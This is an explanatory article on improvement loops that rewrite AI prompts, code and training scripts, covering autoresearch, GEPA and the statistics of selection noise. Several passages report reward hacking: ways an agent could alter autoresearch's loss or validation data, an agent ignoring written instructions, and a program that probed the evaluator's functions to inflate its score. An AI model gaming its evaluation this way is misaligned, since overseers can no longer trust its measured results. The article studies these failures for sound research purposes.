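# Improvement loops for AI systems: how changes to prompts, code and weights are proposed, selected and judged

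## The parts of an improvement loop

An improvement loop repeatedly tests changes to an AI system and keeps those that measure better than the current version. A person, a program or a model proposes each change. Engineers have long used such loops to tune the numerical settings of machine-learning programs, work known as hyperparameter optimization and AutoML. Language models that write working code have widened the range of possible changes, since they can rewrite a prompt, a program, an agent's own code or the recipe that produces another model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

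The survey *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026) divides each cycle into four stages: diagnosing what limits the system, proposing modifications, evaluating them, and integrating the accepted ones. It reserves the term recursive self-improvement for systems that can also rewrite the mechanism that changes them. Most loops leave that mechanism fixed. Wu, Xu and colleagues caution in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) that repeated optimization alone is not recursive improvement.

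### Autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, released a very small working loop, *autoresearch*, in March 2026 (Karpathy, 2026). Its setup consists of three files. `prepare.py` contains the data preparation and evaluation code, and stays fixed. `train.py` contains a small language model, its optimizer and its training loop, and is the only file the agent edits. `program.md` contains the agent's instructions, which a human writes and revises.

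The agent, an ordinary coding assistant such as Claude or Codex, edits `train.py` and starts a training run that lasts exactly five minutes on one GPU. It then checks the validation bits per byte, which is the average number of bits the trained model would need to encode each byte of text outside its training data. A lower figure is better. Because the measure counts bytes and not tokens (the word pieces a model reads), changing the vocabulary does not distort it. The agent keeps the edit if the figure has fallen and otherwise restores the previous file. According to the announcement reprinted in Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, successful edits accumulate as git commits (saved versions). At five minutes per experiment, the agent can run about twelve an hour and a hundred in a night. The fixed time also puts larger models at a disadvantage, since they complete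 fewer training steps. The drawback is that results from different hardware are not comparable.

Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that a two-day run of 700 experiments yielded 20 useful changes, and that together these cut the training time of a larger model by 11 percent. A matching entry appears in the *Leaderboard* of nanochat, Karpathy's codebase for training small models. The *Leaderboard* tracks how long eight H100 GPUs take to train a model that beats OpenAI's GPT-2 on CORE, a combined score from 22 evaluations. According to the entry, a private version of autoresearch searched for changes on a model of depth 12, and those changes cut the training time of a model of depth 24 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. This is better evidence than a falling validation loss on the small model, because the gain carried over to a larger one.

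Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML. He replied that the older methods were far weaker, since here a language model writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* They extracted 14 settings from `train.py`, set a range for each by hand, and gave classical search methods and language-model agents 24 hours of GPU time each, with three repetitions. All started from about 0.991 bits per byte. The code-editing agent lowered this to an average of 0.9770 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.9814 with a smaller open model. TPE, a classical method that samples near settings that have worked before, reached 0.9768. Random search reached 0.9873, about a quarter of the agent's gain with Opus.

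The difference between TPE and the better agent is 0.0002, while repetitions of the same method varied by about ten times as much, so the experiment does not show which is better. It does show that any competent search with the same five-minute test could have achieved much of autoresearch's early gain. How much improvement is possible remains unclear from this experiment. In *Large Discovery Models* (2026), the plain loop levelled off near 0.9767 after about 255 runs, while a different search method on the same hardware and schedule continued to 0.934.

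### Names for the parts

Autoresearch has nearly all the parts that larger loops have, and the same names serve for both.

| Term | Meaning | In autoresearch |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact | The thing the loop changes | `train.py` |
| Candidate | A changed version awaiting a decision | Each newly edited `train.py` |
| Incumbent | The current version, against which candidates compete | The last successful commit |
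| Mutation method | The procedure that produces candidates | A rewrite by the agent |
| Proposer | The model or agent that writes candidates, if there is one | The coding agent |
| Selection score | The measurement that settles what stays | Validation bits per byte |
| Selection set | The tasks or data behind that score | A fixed body of validation text |
| Acceptance rule | The condition for replacing the incumbent or entering the archive | A lower score than the incumbent's |
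| Archive | A store of earlier versions from which later candidates may start | The git history, though each edit starts from the incumbent |
| Harness | The code around a model that controls its prompts, tools, memory and search | The coding assistant's software |
| Held-out score | A measurement on tasks that influenced neither proposals nor selection | None |

Acceptance rules vary in strictness. Autoresearch accepts any decrease in loss. OpenAI's contest for small language models requires a new record to beat the old one by 0.005 nats (about 0.0072 bits per byte) and asks for enough repeated runs to show the difference at p < 0.01, because identical runs give different results. For nanochat's leaderboard, Karpathy also rejects changes that bloat the code or work at only one model size. A loop that always edits the current best version can get stuck when no single edit improves it. Loops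 that evolve coding agents instead keep an archive of many versions and can branch from a weaker one.

The last row of the table matters most for judging results. Autoresearch tests edits on the same validation text hundreds of times, so some accepted edits may help only on that text. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, added a test on data the search had not used. Shin had an agent search for better ways to combine professional forecasts of euro-area growth, scored on data up to 2016. Three separate searches ran 661 experiments in total. Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches had finished, then scored each search's winner on them once.

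On the selection set, the three winners had errors 14, 49 and 19 percent below those of a simple average of the forecasts. On the later data, the first two beat the average by 5.5 and 19 percent, and the third did 9 percent worse. The overstatement, meaning the gain on the selection set minus the gain on held-out tasks, was therefore about 9, 30 and 28 percentage points. Overfitting may not account for all of it, because the later period includes the pandemic. Without the four quarters of 2020, the first method kept nearly all of its 14 percent gain, while the third did even worse. With only 36 quarters of later data, none of the differences is statistically reliable.

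Reward hacking, a separate danger, means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. In autoresearch, an agent could do this by lengthening the training time, shrinking the validation text or rewriting the function that computes the loss. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) uses autoresearch as a test case, and its task instructions explicitly forbid all three, but instructions work only if the agent follows them. The grader in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) goes further on a similar task by failing any script that alters the validation tokens.

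Shin's logs show that an agent can fail to follow written instructions. The agent was told not to combine the given method with others, but its most successful search ended in a ranking-based combination. This broke the instructions but was hardly reward hacking, since the forecasts did improve on later data. A held-out score doesn't catch every hack, however. If the same faulty grader marks both sets of tasks, an exploit raises both scores, and the measured overstatement is near zero.

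### Prompts, code and weights as artifacts

The choice of artifact largely determines how much effort each iteration of the loop takes. Prompts are the easiest to change. One model call can write a new version, a test only requires running the model on some tasks, and restoring the old text undoes the edit completely. But a new prompt can only elicit abilities the model already has.

Code is about as easy to edit and just as easy to restore, but a candidate may fail to run. When Ferreira and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, as the proposer, between 87 and 94 percent of its rewrites of `train.py` failed. Testing time depends on what the code does. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, applied a variant of autoresearch to a text-parsing program. Each candidate only had to pass the test suite and run a speed benchmark. Simon Willison counts 93 commits from around 120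 experiments, and one change cut parsing time by about 12 percent. In autoresearch itself, the artifact is also code, but it trains a model, so every test takes five minutes.

A change to weights usually requires a training run before it can be tested. The result is a large array of numbers that nobody can review line by line, and one training step can shift behaviour on tasks very different from those in the training data. The operator can easily undo the change if they saved the old weights, but without that copy, further training is not guaranteed to recover them.

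*VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) includes a loop that edits both code and weights, so the two kinds of change can be compared directly. The agent noticed that its harness was calling the wrong Python installation, and fixing this raised the number of solved validation tasks from 45 to 55 out of 150, with no change to the weights. The agent then enlarged the training data from 1,536 software issues to 4,096 and trained a model on them. The model solved 54 tasks after one pass over the data and 68 after a second. The first pass looked like a failure, and a loop that discarded it immediately would have missed the largest gain. Slow and expensive tests make that mistake more likely, because they leave less budget for following up on a poor result.

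### What can serve as a selection signal

A loop improves whatever its score measures, so each kind of signal leaves its own gap.

- **Exact tests**, such as a program's test suite or a proof checker, miss every requirement that nobody wrote into the test.
- **Simulators** and short trial runs miss the ways in which the real setting differs. Karpathy found that a batch size tuned on nanochat's depth-12 model was too small for a model of depth 26.
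- **Labelled answers** miss errors in the labels, and they give full marks to a right answer from bad reasoning or from memory.
- **A model's judgement** misses the faults that the judging model cannot recognize, and can reward length or a confident tone.
- **Pairwise comparison**, in which a judge picks the better of two outputs, gives an order without a size. The winner of a pair may still be bad.
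- **Agreement among a model's own answers** misses any error the model makes consistently.

Loops often combine several of these. Lütke's loop used exact tests to reject broken code and a timing benchmark to rank the versions that passed, so the agent could not make the code faster by breaking behavior the tests covered.

### From proof to testing

An older design set a much higher bar for accepting a change. The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites. It contains axioms that formally describe its hardware, environment, code and goal. It makes a rewrite only after proving from these axioms that switching now has a higher expected value than continuing to search. Continuing to search might turn up a better rewrite, so proving that a rewrite improves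 on the current code is not enough.

Nobody can supply such a proof for a language model in ordinary use. It would need axioms precise enough to derive how billions of learned weights respond to a changed prompt, and on which questions. Even for simpler systems, a search may be unable to find a proof for a useful change in reasonable time. Testing only requires running the candidate and the incumbent on the same tasks and comparing their scores. A loop that relies on testing can accept changes that nobody can explain, but without certainty that they are improvements. The strength of the evidence depends on how many tasks the test contains and how much the results vary.

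### The standard error of a measured gain

Suppose a candidate and an incumbent attempt the same n tasks. For each task, subtract the incumbent's score from the candidate's. The average of these differences is the measured gain. If v is the variance of the difference from task to task, and the tasks are independent of one another, then

standard error of the gain ≈ √(v / n).

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured gain and the true gain, meaning the gain on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. With pass-or-fail tasks, each difference is +1, 0 or −1. Suppose the candidate passes and the incumbent fails on 12 percent of all tasks, and the reverse happens on 8 percent. The true gain is then 4 percentage points, and v, the variance of the differences, is about 0.2. On 16 tasks the standard error is √(0.2/16), or about 11 points. On 256 tasks, sixteen times as many, it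 is 2.8 points, a quarter as large.

On 16 tasks, a candidate with no advantage will show a gain of 11 points or more roughly one time in six, and a real gain of 4 points can't be distinguished from noise. Even with 256 tasks, a 4-point gain is only 1.4 standard errors above zero, and reaching two standard errors takes about 500 tasks. Testing both versions on the same tasks already reduces the noise considerably. If each version were tested on its own separate sample and solved about half the tasks, v would be 0.5 instead of 0.2. The formula also assumes a single comparison. Picking the best of several candidates biases the measured gain upward, in addition to the noise.

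If v was also about 0.2 in the software tasks of *VibeTraining-Bench*, the standard error on 150 tasks was 3.7 points. The second training pass added 9.3 points, which is hard to attribute to chance. The harness repair added 6.7 points, less than two standard errors, but the mechanical fault it fixed is a reason to believe the gain was real.

When the artifact is training code, adding test tasks does not remove all the noise, because the same code produces a different model each time it runs. The relevant sample size is then the number of training runs. Before the autoresearch changes, Karpathy trained the nanochat record-holder seven times with identical settings. CORE scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268 with a mean of 0.2571, and three of the seven runs fell below the GPT-2 threshold of 0.2565. The standard error of that mean is about 0.002, more than three times its margin over the threshold.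 With the autoresearch changes and a shorter training time, five runs averaged 0.2690. If these runs varied as much as the earlier seven, their average is more than five standard errors above the threshold, so a lucky run does not explain the 1.80-hour record.

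## GEPA: rewriting prompts from records of their failures

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is an improvement loop for prompts. A language model reads records of how a prompt performed on a few tasks, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) start from the observation that a failed attempt leaves behind reasoning, tool calls and error messages. Reinforcement learning usually reduces these to one number, while a language model can read them directly.

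The artifact may contain several prompts. A question-answering system might call a model once to write a search query, once to summarize the results and once to answer the question. Each of these calls is a module with its own prompt. GEPA changes only the prompts, not the model's weights or the code that connects the modules.

### One iteration, step by step

GEPA uses two sets of tasks, a feedback set that the proposer learns from and a selection set. It first scores the starting prompts on the whole selection set, then repeats the following steps until it reaches its limit on rollouts, where a rollout is one scored run of the system on one task.

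1. Pick a parent from the archive, and pick one of its modules, taking the modules in turn.
2. Run the parent on three random tasks from the feedback set, and record the reasoning, outputs, scores and any text that the evaluator produces.
3. Show a model the module's current prompt and these records, and ask it for a better instruction.
4. Run the child on the same three tasks, and discard it unless its average score beats the parent's.
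5. Score a surviving child on the whole selection set and add it to the archive.

At the end, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the selection set.

Step 3 uses a short request for the model to collect specialized facts about the task and put them in the new instruction, along with any general strategy that worked. The evaluator's text can be very specific. For question answering, it lists the documents the system still has to find, and for instruction following, it lists the constraints the answer broke.

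One module wrote the second search query for questions that need several Wikipedia articles. Its starting prompt was a single line naming the inputs and the output. GEPA's final prompt for GPT-4.1 mini included the explanation that the first search usually covers only part of what the question involves, so the second query should target what is missing rather than paraphrase the question. In the prompt's example, the first result describes a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the second query should search for the region.

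Three tasks are too few to reliably tell whether a child is better than its parent. Suppose the tasks are pass-or-fail and the two get different results on 20 percent of them. If each passes half of those, the child is no better, yet it survives step 4 about 22 percent of the time. A child that is truly 4 percentage points better survives about 27 percent of the time. Real children probably survive more often than this, because the proposer has just read the three tasks. Step 4 mainly saves money by removing rewrites that fix nothing. Finer comparisons use the selection set, which takes up most of the rollouts.

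### Earlier ways of producing candidates

Earlier prompt optimizers gave the proposer less information. OPRO (2023) repeatedly showed a model the objective and examples of past solutions (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026, *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*). Promptbreeder (2023) also used a language model to evolve prompts. MIPROv2 (2024) writes its candidates before the main search begins. In its most thorough setting, it prepares 18 instructions and 18 sets of worked examples, then uses TPE, the classical method that matched the agent on autoresearch, to find the combination that scores best. When a combination scores poorly, MIPROv2 shifts its search towards other combinations, whereas GEPA uses the failure itself to write a new instruction.

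### Selection from the Pareto frontier

GEPA compares prompts on each selection task separately to avoid getting stuck on one strategy. It keeps every prompt that has the best score on at least one task as a possible parent. It then removes any prompt that another dominates, meaning that the other scores at least as well on every task and better on at least one. The remaining prompts form the Pareto frontier. The invented scores below illustrate this.

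| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average | Chance of becoming the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.625 | 75% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.525 | 25% |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.575 | 0% |

Prompt B has the lowest average, but it is the only one that handles task 4. If a later prompt combined the strengths of A and B, its average would be 0.8. Prompt C has a higher average than B and ties for the best score on task 2, but A dominates it, so GEPA no longer builds on it. GEPA selects each remaining prompt with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which it has the best score, which is three for A and one for B.

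Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, keeping the rest of the loop the same. The average test score was 48.8 with the starting prompts. It rose to 54.9 when the loop always edited the best prompt, to 54.0 when it kept the top four, and to 61.3 with Pareto selection. The differences are large, but the paper gives one score per setting, with no range across repeated searches. One lucky answer can also put a prompt on the frontier. And because GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average among many, that average overstates the prompt's performance, by an amount that later tests measured.

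### Merging two prompts

GEPA can also produce a candidate by merging two existing ones. Both must descend from a common ancestor, neither may descend from the other, and neither may have a lower average score than the ancestor. They must also differ from the ancestor in different modules. If one has an improved query prompt and the other an improved answer prompt, the merged candidate gets both. Where both have a new prompt for the same module, it gets the one from the descendant with the higher average score. Merging copies whole prompts without blending their wording, so it can't produce anything new in a system with only one module.

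GEPA attempted at most five merges per search in the experiments. With GPT-4.1 mini, merging raised the average over six benchmarks from 65.2 to 66.4. With Qwen3 8B, merging lowered the average from 54.9 to 52.4, and on one benchmark the resulting prompt did worse than the starting prompt. Agrawal and colleagues suspect the merges came at the wrong time, since the experiments used the same settings for both models.

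### Comparison with GRPO and MIPROv2

GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that changes a model's weights. It samples a group of attempts at each task, here 12, and trains the model towards those that scored above the group's average. Agrawal and colleagues gave GRPO 24,000 training rollouts per benchmark and capped GEPA at roughly as many rollouts as MIPROv2 used.

In HotpotQA, a system answers questions that require information from several articles. In HoVer, it must find all the articles needed to check a claim. IFBench tests whether a system follows precise instructions about its output, and PUPA tests whether it can use an untrusted outside model without revealing private information. The other two benchmarks test mathematics. The table gives test scores for Qwen3 8B.

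| Benchmark | Starting prompt | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

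GEPA beats GRPO most clearly on HotpotQA and HoVer, by 19 and 14 points. Each benchmark has 300 test tasks, so the standard error of the difference is only about 4 points even if the two systems' failures are unrelated. GEPA's leads on IFBench and LiveBench-Math could be due to chance. GRPO's lead on AIME could be too, since it amounts to fewer than two of the 30 questions.

The paper's claim of "up to 35x fewer rollouts" counts only the rollouts GEPA used before it found its winning prompt. On IFBench that took 678 rollouts, but GEPA used the rest of its budget searching for a better prompt and found none. Counting full budgets, GEPA used 3.4 to 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO.

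GRPO also received less information, because it learned only from scores, while GEPA's proposer could read text feedback, such as which documents were missing. The comparison can't separate the benefit of rewriting prompts from the benefit of this extra text. But feedback text alone does not explain GEPA's lead over other prompt optimizers. In the tests on GPT-4.1 mini, TextGrad, an earlier method that also revises prompts from written criticism, had the same feedback functions as GEPA, except for comments on individual modules. TextGrad averaged 59.1, compared with 65.2 for GEPA, 58.7 for MIPROv2 and 53.0 for the starting prompts.

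GEPA beat MIPROv2 in all 12 comparisons across the two models, which is stronger evidence than most of the individual margins. Its prompts were also up to 9.2 times shorter, because MIPROv2 fills its prompts with worked examples. Prompts that GEPA developed with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average to 62.0 when used unchanged, which suggests that they contain knowledge about the tasks and not just tricks that work on one model.

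The same loop can make prompts worse if someone reverses the score. Agrawal and colleagues had GEPA search for harmful additions that left the task description intact. The resulting prompt included trivia about honey, rivers and sleeping dolphins, and it cut GPT-5 Mini's AIME-2025 score from 76 to 10 percent. Most of the failed answers ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number.

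### optimize_anything: the same loop for other text

*optimize_anything* (Agrawal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends GEPA to any artifact that can be written as text, including programs, agents and drawings in code. The user supplies a function that returns a score and, optionally, diagnostic information such as compiler errors, timings or a rendered image. Because a small syntax error can make a program score zero, the tool adds a step that repairs such errors before evaluation.

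It can work on one problem, on a batch of related problems that each get their own solution, or on a set of examples from which a single artifact must generalize. The largest gain came from the third use, on a set of abstract grid puzzles called ARC-AGI. The loop started with a ten-line agent that called Gemini 3 Flash once per puzzle and turned it into a program of more than 300 lines. The new agent infers a rule, writes code for it, checks the code and tries up to two repairs. If that fails, it prompts the model for the answer directly. The test score rose from 32.5 to 89.5 percent. The new agent can make several calls per puzzle, and the paper does not compare the two agents at an equal number of calls, so extra compute may explain part of the gain.

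In a smaller case, the loop wrote advice for coding agents working on one software library. The advice raised Claude Haiku 4.5's pass rate from 79.3 to 98.3 percent.

Agrawal and colleagues also measured the value of diagnostic information by removing it. When the proposer received diagnostics, 32.3 percent of the GPU programs ran at least 1.1 times as fast as the standard version, compared with 12.9 percent when it received only the score. On a prompt task, the diagnostics were just separate scores for different aspects of the answer. They still reduced the rollouts needed to reach a validation score of 0.80 from about 600 to 100, and raised the final test score from 82.5 to 86.3.

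Searching for solutions to related problems together gave mixed results. Joint search matched or beat the standard version on 90 percent of 20 randomly chosen GPU problems, compared with 50 percent for separate searches. The two approaches reached a speedup of 20 percent or more on the same share of problems. On packing circles into a square, where a good arrangement for one number of circles helps little in finding one for another number, adding ten other problem sizes lowered the score from 2.636 to 2.597.

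Results also depended on which model proposed the changes. With GPT-5.1 as the proposer, GPT-4.1 mini's score on AIME rose from 46.7 to 60.0 percent, while with the much cheaper GPT-5-nano it rose only to 50.0. The method does not always beat classical search. On 56 numerical problems, it tied with the optimizer Optuna on 40, won 7 and lost 9. The paper's summary instead gives 7 wins out of 10, on problems chosen because Optuna struggled with them.

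### Replacing the score with a comparison

All these loops need a way to score each answer, which can require many labelled examples. In *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried replacing the score with a model's judgement. The model compares the parent's and child's outputs on each of the three feedback tasks and picks the better one. The child passes if it wins at least as many comparisons as the parent.

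One version, Adaptive Focus, still uses labelled validation tasks to choose parents. Every ten iterations, a model decides whether the judge should look at accuracy alone, at accuracy and reasoning, or at overall quality. The other version, Soft Elo, chooses parents by a rating like those of chess players. Every candidate starts at 1600. If the child has rating R_c and its opponent R_o, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_o − R_c)/400))

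new R_c = R_c + 32 · c · (S − expected score),

where S is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. With equal ratings and c = 1, a win lifts the child to 1616. Each child meets its parent and three other candidates on three tasks each, which makes 12 verdicts. The weight c, between 0 and 1, is the average probability that the working model gave to the words of its previous answer. It therefore reflects confidence in answering, which may differ from confidence in judging.

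Liu and colleagues tested five model configurations on four of GEPA's benchmarks. Their headline result is that the method matches or beats ordinary GEPA in all 20 cases, but this uses the best of six variants in each case. Adaptive Focus alone beat GEPA in 17 cases, and Soft Elo alone did so in 12. Averaged over all 20, GEPA scored 71.2, Adaptive Focus 74.4 and Soft Elo 71.8. The test sets had only 30 or 50 tasks, and three repeats of Soft Elo on HotpotQA with the same settings scored 57.6, 68.4 and 61.2. The individual cases are therefore weak evidence, although luck alone is unlikely to explain 17 wins out of 20.

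The judge in these experiments acted as a second filter, because it saw only child prompts that had already beaten their parents on the ordinary three-task score. Liu and colleagues also used labelled validation tasks to choose the final prompt in every version. The results show that a judge can help when labels are scarce (the validation sets had at most 30 tasks), but they don't show that the loop works without labels.

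Because of the extra filter, Adaptive Focus needed about 1.7 times as many model calls as GEPA, and Soft Elo needed about 2.4 times as many. On a coding task about scheduling database transactions, choosing parents without any task score lowered the result by 7 percent with one judge and 14 percent with another. Having the judge compare two programs still worked better than having it grade each one separately. In one circle-packing test, comparison led to a score of 1.88 and separate grading to 1.12.

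### How much the start matters

GEPA usually begins from one simple prompt, and its early rewrites shape what follows. Sakarvadia and colleagues studied this across five tasks, including circle packing, cloud scheduling and a prompt for school mathematics. They built 12 simple loops by combining each of four mutation prompts with each of three rules for choosing parents. One mutation prompt was in the style of OPRO and another in the style of GEPA. No combination was best throughout, and the ranking changed with the task and the model. The results show how much the mutation prompt matters, but they don't settle whether GEPA's mutation prompt is better, because these loops lack GEPA's three-task test and its Pareto frontier.

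As a control, the same model repeatedly rewrote the starting candidate without seeing any results, using the same number of tokens. On every task, this parallel search beat some of the loops but not all of them. In the loops, new candidates became more alike over time, and forcing more variety did not reliably help. The median score of a run's first 15 candidates was a better predictor of its best score.

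Sakarvadia and colleagues therefore spent part of the budget on parallel search, then started each loop from the best candidates found. For the same total budget, this beat both purely parallel and purely sequential search on average. It also improved the results of three established systems, including *optimize_anything*, by 2 to 21 percent. They switched when parallel search stopped improving, but they set the threshold for this after looking at the curves, so a new user might choose a worse moment. They also judged each run by the highest score it reached during the search, so it is unclear how much of the gain on the mathematics prompt would carry over to new problems.

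On a cloud-routing task, some high scores came from reward hacking. One program searched the running software for the evaluator's functions and tried to use them to test its options before answering. Genuine solutions levelled off at about 0.01, so the researchers excluded any program that scored above 0.015.

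## Selection noise in prompt loops: how far reported gains exceed real ones

GEPA returns the prompt with the top score, but part of that score may come from selection tasks that happen to suit the prompt. The more prompts a loop compares, the more luck the top score tends to contain. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured it in loops where Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. With small selection sets, much of the reported gain was luck, and stricter rules for accepting changes did not lead to better instructions.

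### Why the best of several candidates is overrated

Suppose a loop scores K candidates and the incumbent on the same n tasks. Each candidate's measured gain over the incumbent has three parts:

measured gain = true gain + shared error + own error.

The shared error comes mainly from the incumbent. If the incumbent does unusually badly on these tasks, every candidate's measured gain rises by the same amount, so this error cannot change which candidate comes first. Each candidate also has its own error, which averages zero across all candidates but is positive on average among the winners, because a positive error helps a candidate win.

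Hu and Tang assume that true gains and errors follow normal distributions. The best-scoring candidate's gain is then too high by an average of

overstatement = (1 − h²) · σ · κ + average shared error.

- **e** is the typical size of the own error, with e² = u/n. Here u is half the variance, from task to task, of the difference between two candidates' scores. It is half because the difference contains the own errors of both.
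- **s** is the spread of the candidates' true gains.
- **σ** is the spread of their measured gains, apart from the shared error, with σ² = s² + e².
- **h²** = s²/σ² is the share of that measured variation that reflects real differences.
- **κ** is the expected largest value among K draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen.

The product σκ is the winner's expected lead over the average candidate. A fraction h² of that lead is real and the rest is luck. On a fresh random selection set, the average shared error is zero.

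If four candidates are equally good and any two get different results on 20 percent of tasks, the per-task difference between two candidates has a variance of 0.2, so u is 0.1. Since s and h² are zero, the overstatement is 1.03 · √(0.1/n). With 16 tasks, the highest-scoring candidate will appear about 8 points better than it is, on average. With 256 tasks, it will appear about 2 points better.

Real differences between candidates reduce the overstatement. If s, the standard deviation of the candidates' true scores, is 8 points, the winner on 16 tasks leads the average candidate by 11.6 points, and about half of that lead is real. On 256 tasks, only half a point of the lead comes from luck.

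The formula covers every winner, but a loop keeps only those that also appear to beat the incumbent. This filter adds to the bias when most proposals are harmful. A single candidate whose true score is one standard error below the incumbent's will still appear better about one time in six. When it does, its measured gain is on average 1.5 standard errors too high.

### Gains on 16 and 256 selection tasks

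Hu and Tang tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on three sets of tasks. In TREC, the model sorts questions into 50 types. In Banking77, it sorts messages from bank customers into 77 types, and in GSM8K, it solves school mathematics problems. Each loop began with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, the model read its current instruction and four tasks it had failed, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. The best version replaced the current one if it scored higher on the selection set, which stayed the same throughout. Another 600 tasks from each source served as the held-out set.

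In some exploratory runs, the researchers scored every candidate on the held-out tasks. On TREC, at least three quarters of the first rewrites helped, because the starting sentence contained so little information. After the first round, only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites improved on the current prompt, depending on the model and task. The average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using a larger model to propose rewrites made little difference to these figures.

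Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses and tests before running the main study. They drew new held-out tasks and ran each loop eight times. The failures shown to the proposer now came from a separate pool, so a larger selection set improved the measurement without giving the proposer more information. The table shows the results in percentage points. The excess is the final instruction's selection score minus its held-out accuracy.

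| Task and model size | Real gain, 16 tasks | Real gain, 256 tasks | Excess, 16 tasks | Excess, 256 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7B | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

Final selection scores exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 tasks and by 1 to 5 points with 256. This gap differs slightly from the overstatement of the gain, because the starting instruction can also score too high or too low on a small set. After correcting for this, reported gains in the second half of the runs exceeded real ones by an average of 13.6 points with 16 tasks, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256. On Banking77 with 16 tasks, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

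The larger selection set clearly raised real gains on TREC, but not on Banking77 or GSM8K. A likely reason is that measuring prompts more precisely helps only when the proposer produces some that are better than the original. In the exploratory runs, at most a quarter of the 1.5B model's first rewrites helped on Banking77, and none did on GSM8K.

The weak starting sentence made real progress easy on TREC, so Hu and Tang also tested a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from a competent instruction. With 16 selection tasks, the reported gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2 points. With 256 tasks, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and held-out accuracy rose by 4.6 and 2.0. This is weaker evidence than the main study because the researchers added four of the eight repetitions after seeing the first four. The results suggest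 that once the easy improvements are gone, nearly all of a loop's reported gain can be luck when the selection set is small.

### The same test on GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang also ran GEPA and MIPROv2, using Qwen3.5-4B to do the tasks and a 27-billion-parameter model to write the prompts. They repeated each search five times. The GEPA figures below are for a budget of 1,000 rollouts.

| Optimizer and task | Reported gain, 16 tasks | Real gain, 16 tasks | Reported gain, 256 tasks | Real gain, 256 tasks |
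|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

A larger selection set made GEPA's reported gains far more accurate but did not make its prompts better. Scoring one candidate on 256 tasks uses about a quarter of a 1,000-rollout limit, so GEPA could find very few candidates. With 2,250 rollouts, it collected 91 prompts when the set had 16 tasks and 9 when it had 256. The real gains on TREC were nearly the same, at 18.5 and 19.0 points. With the smaller set, the extra search seems to have made up for less accurate selection.

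MIPROv2 writes its instructions before the main search, and it produced almost exactly the same ones with the smaller and larger sets. The larger set could therefore help only by improving the choice among them. It doubled the real gain on TREC in all five repetitions but required sixteen times as much evaluation.

Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the formula predicts. The formula assumes fresh tasks, but GEPA had already used the same tasks to choose which prompts to build on. This doesn't undermine the gains Agrawal and colleagues published for GEPA, because they measured them on separate test tasks.

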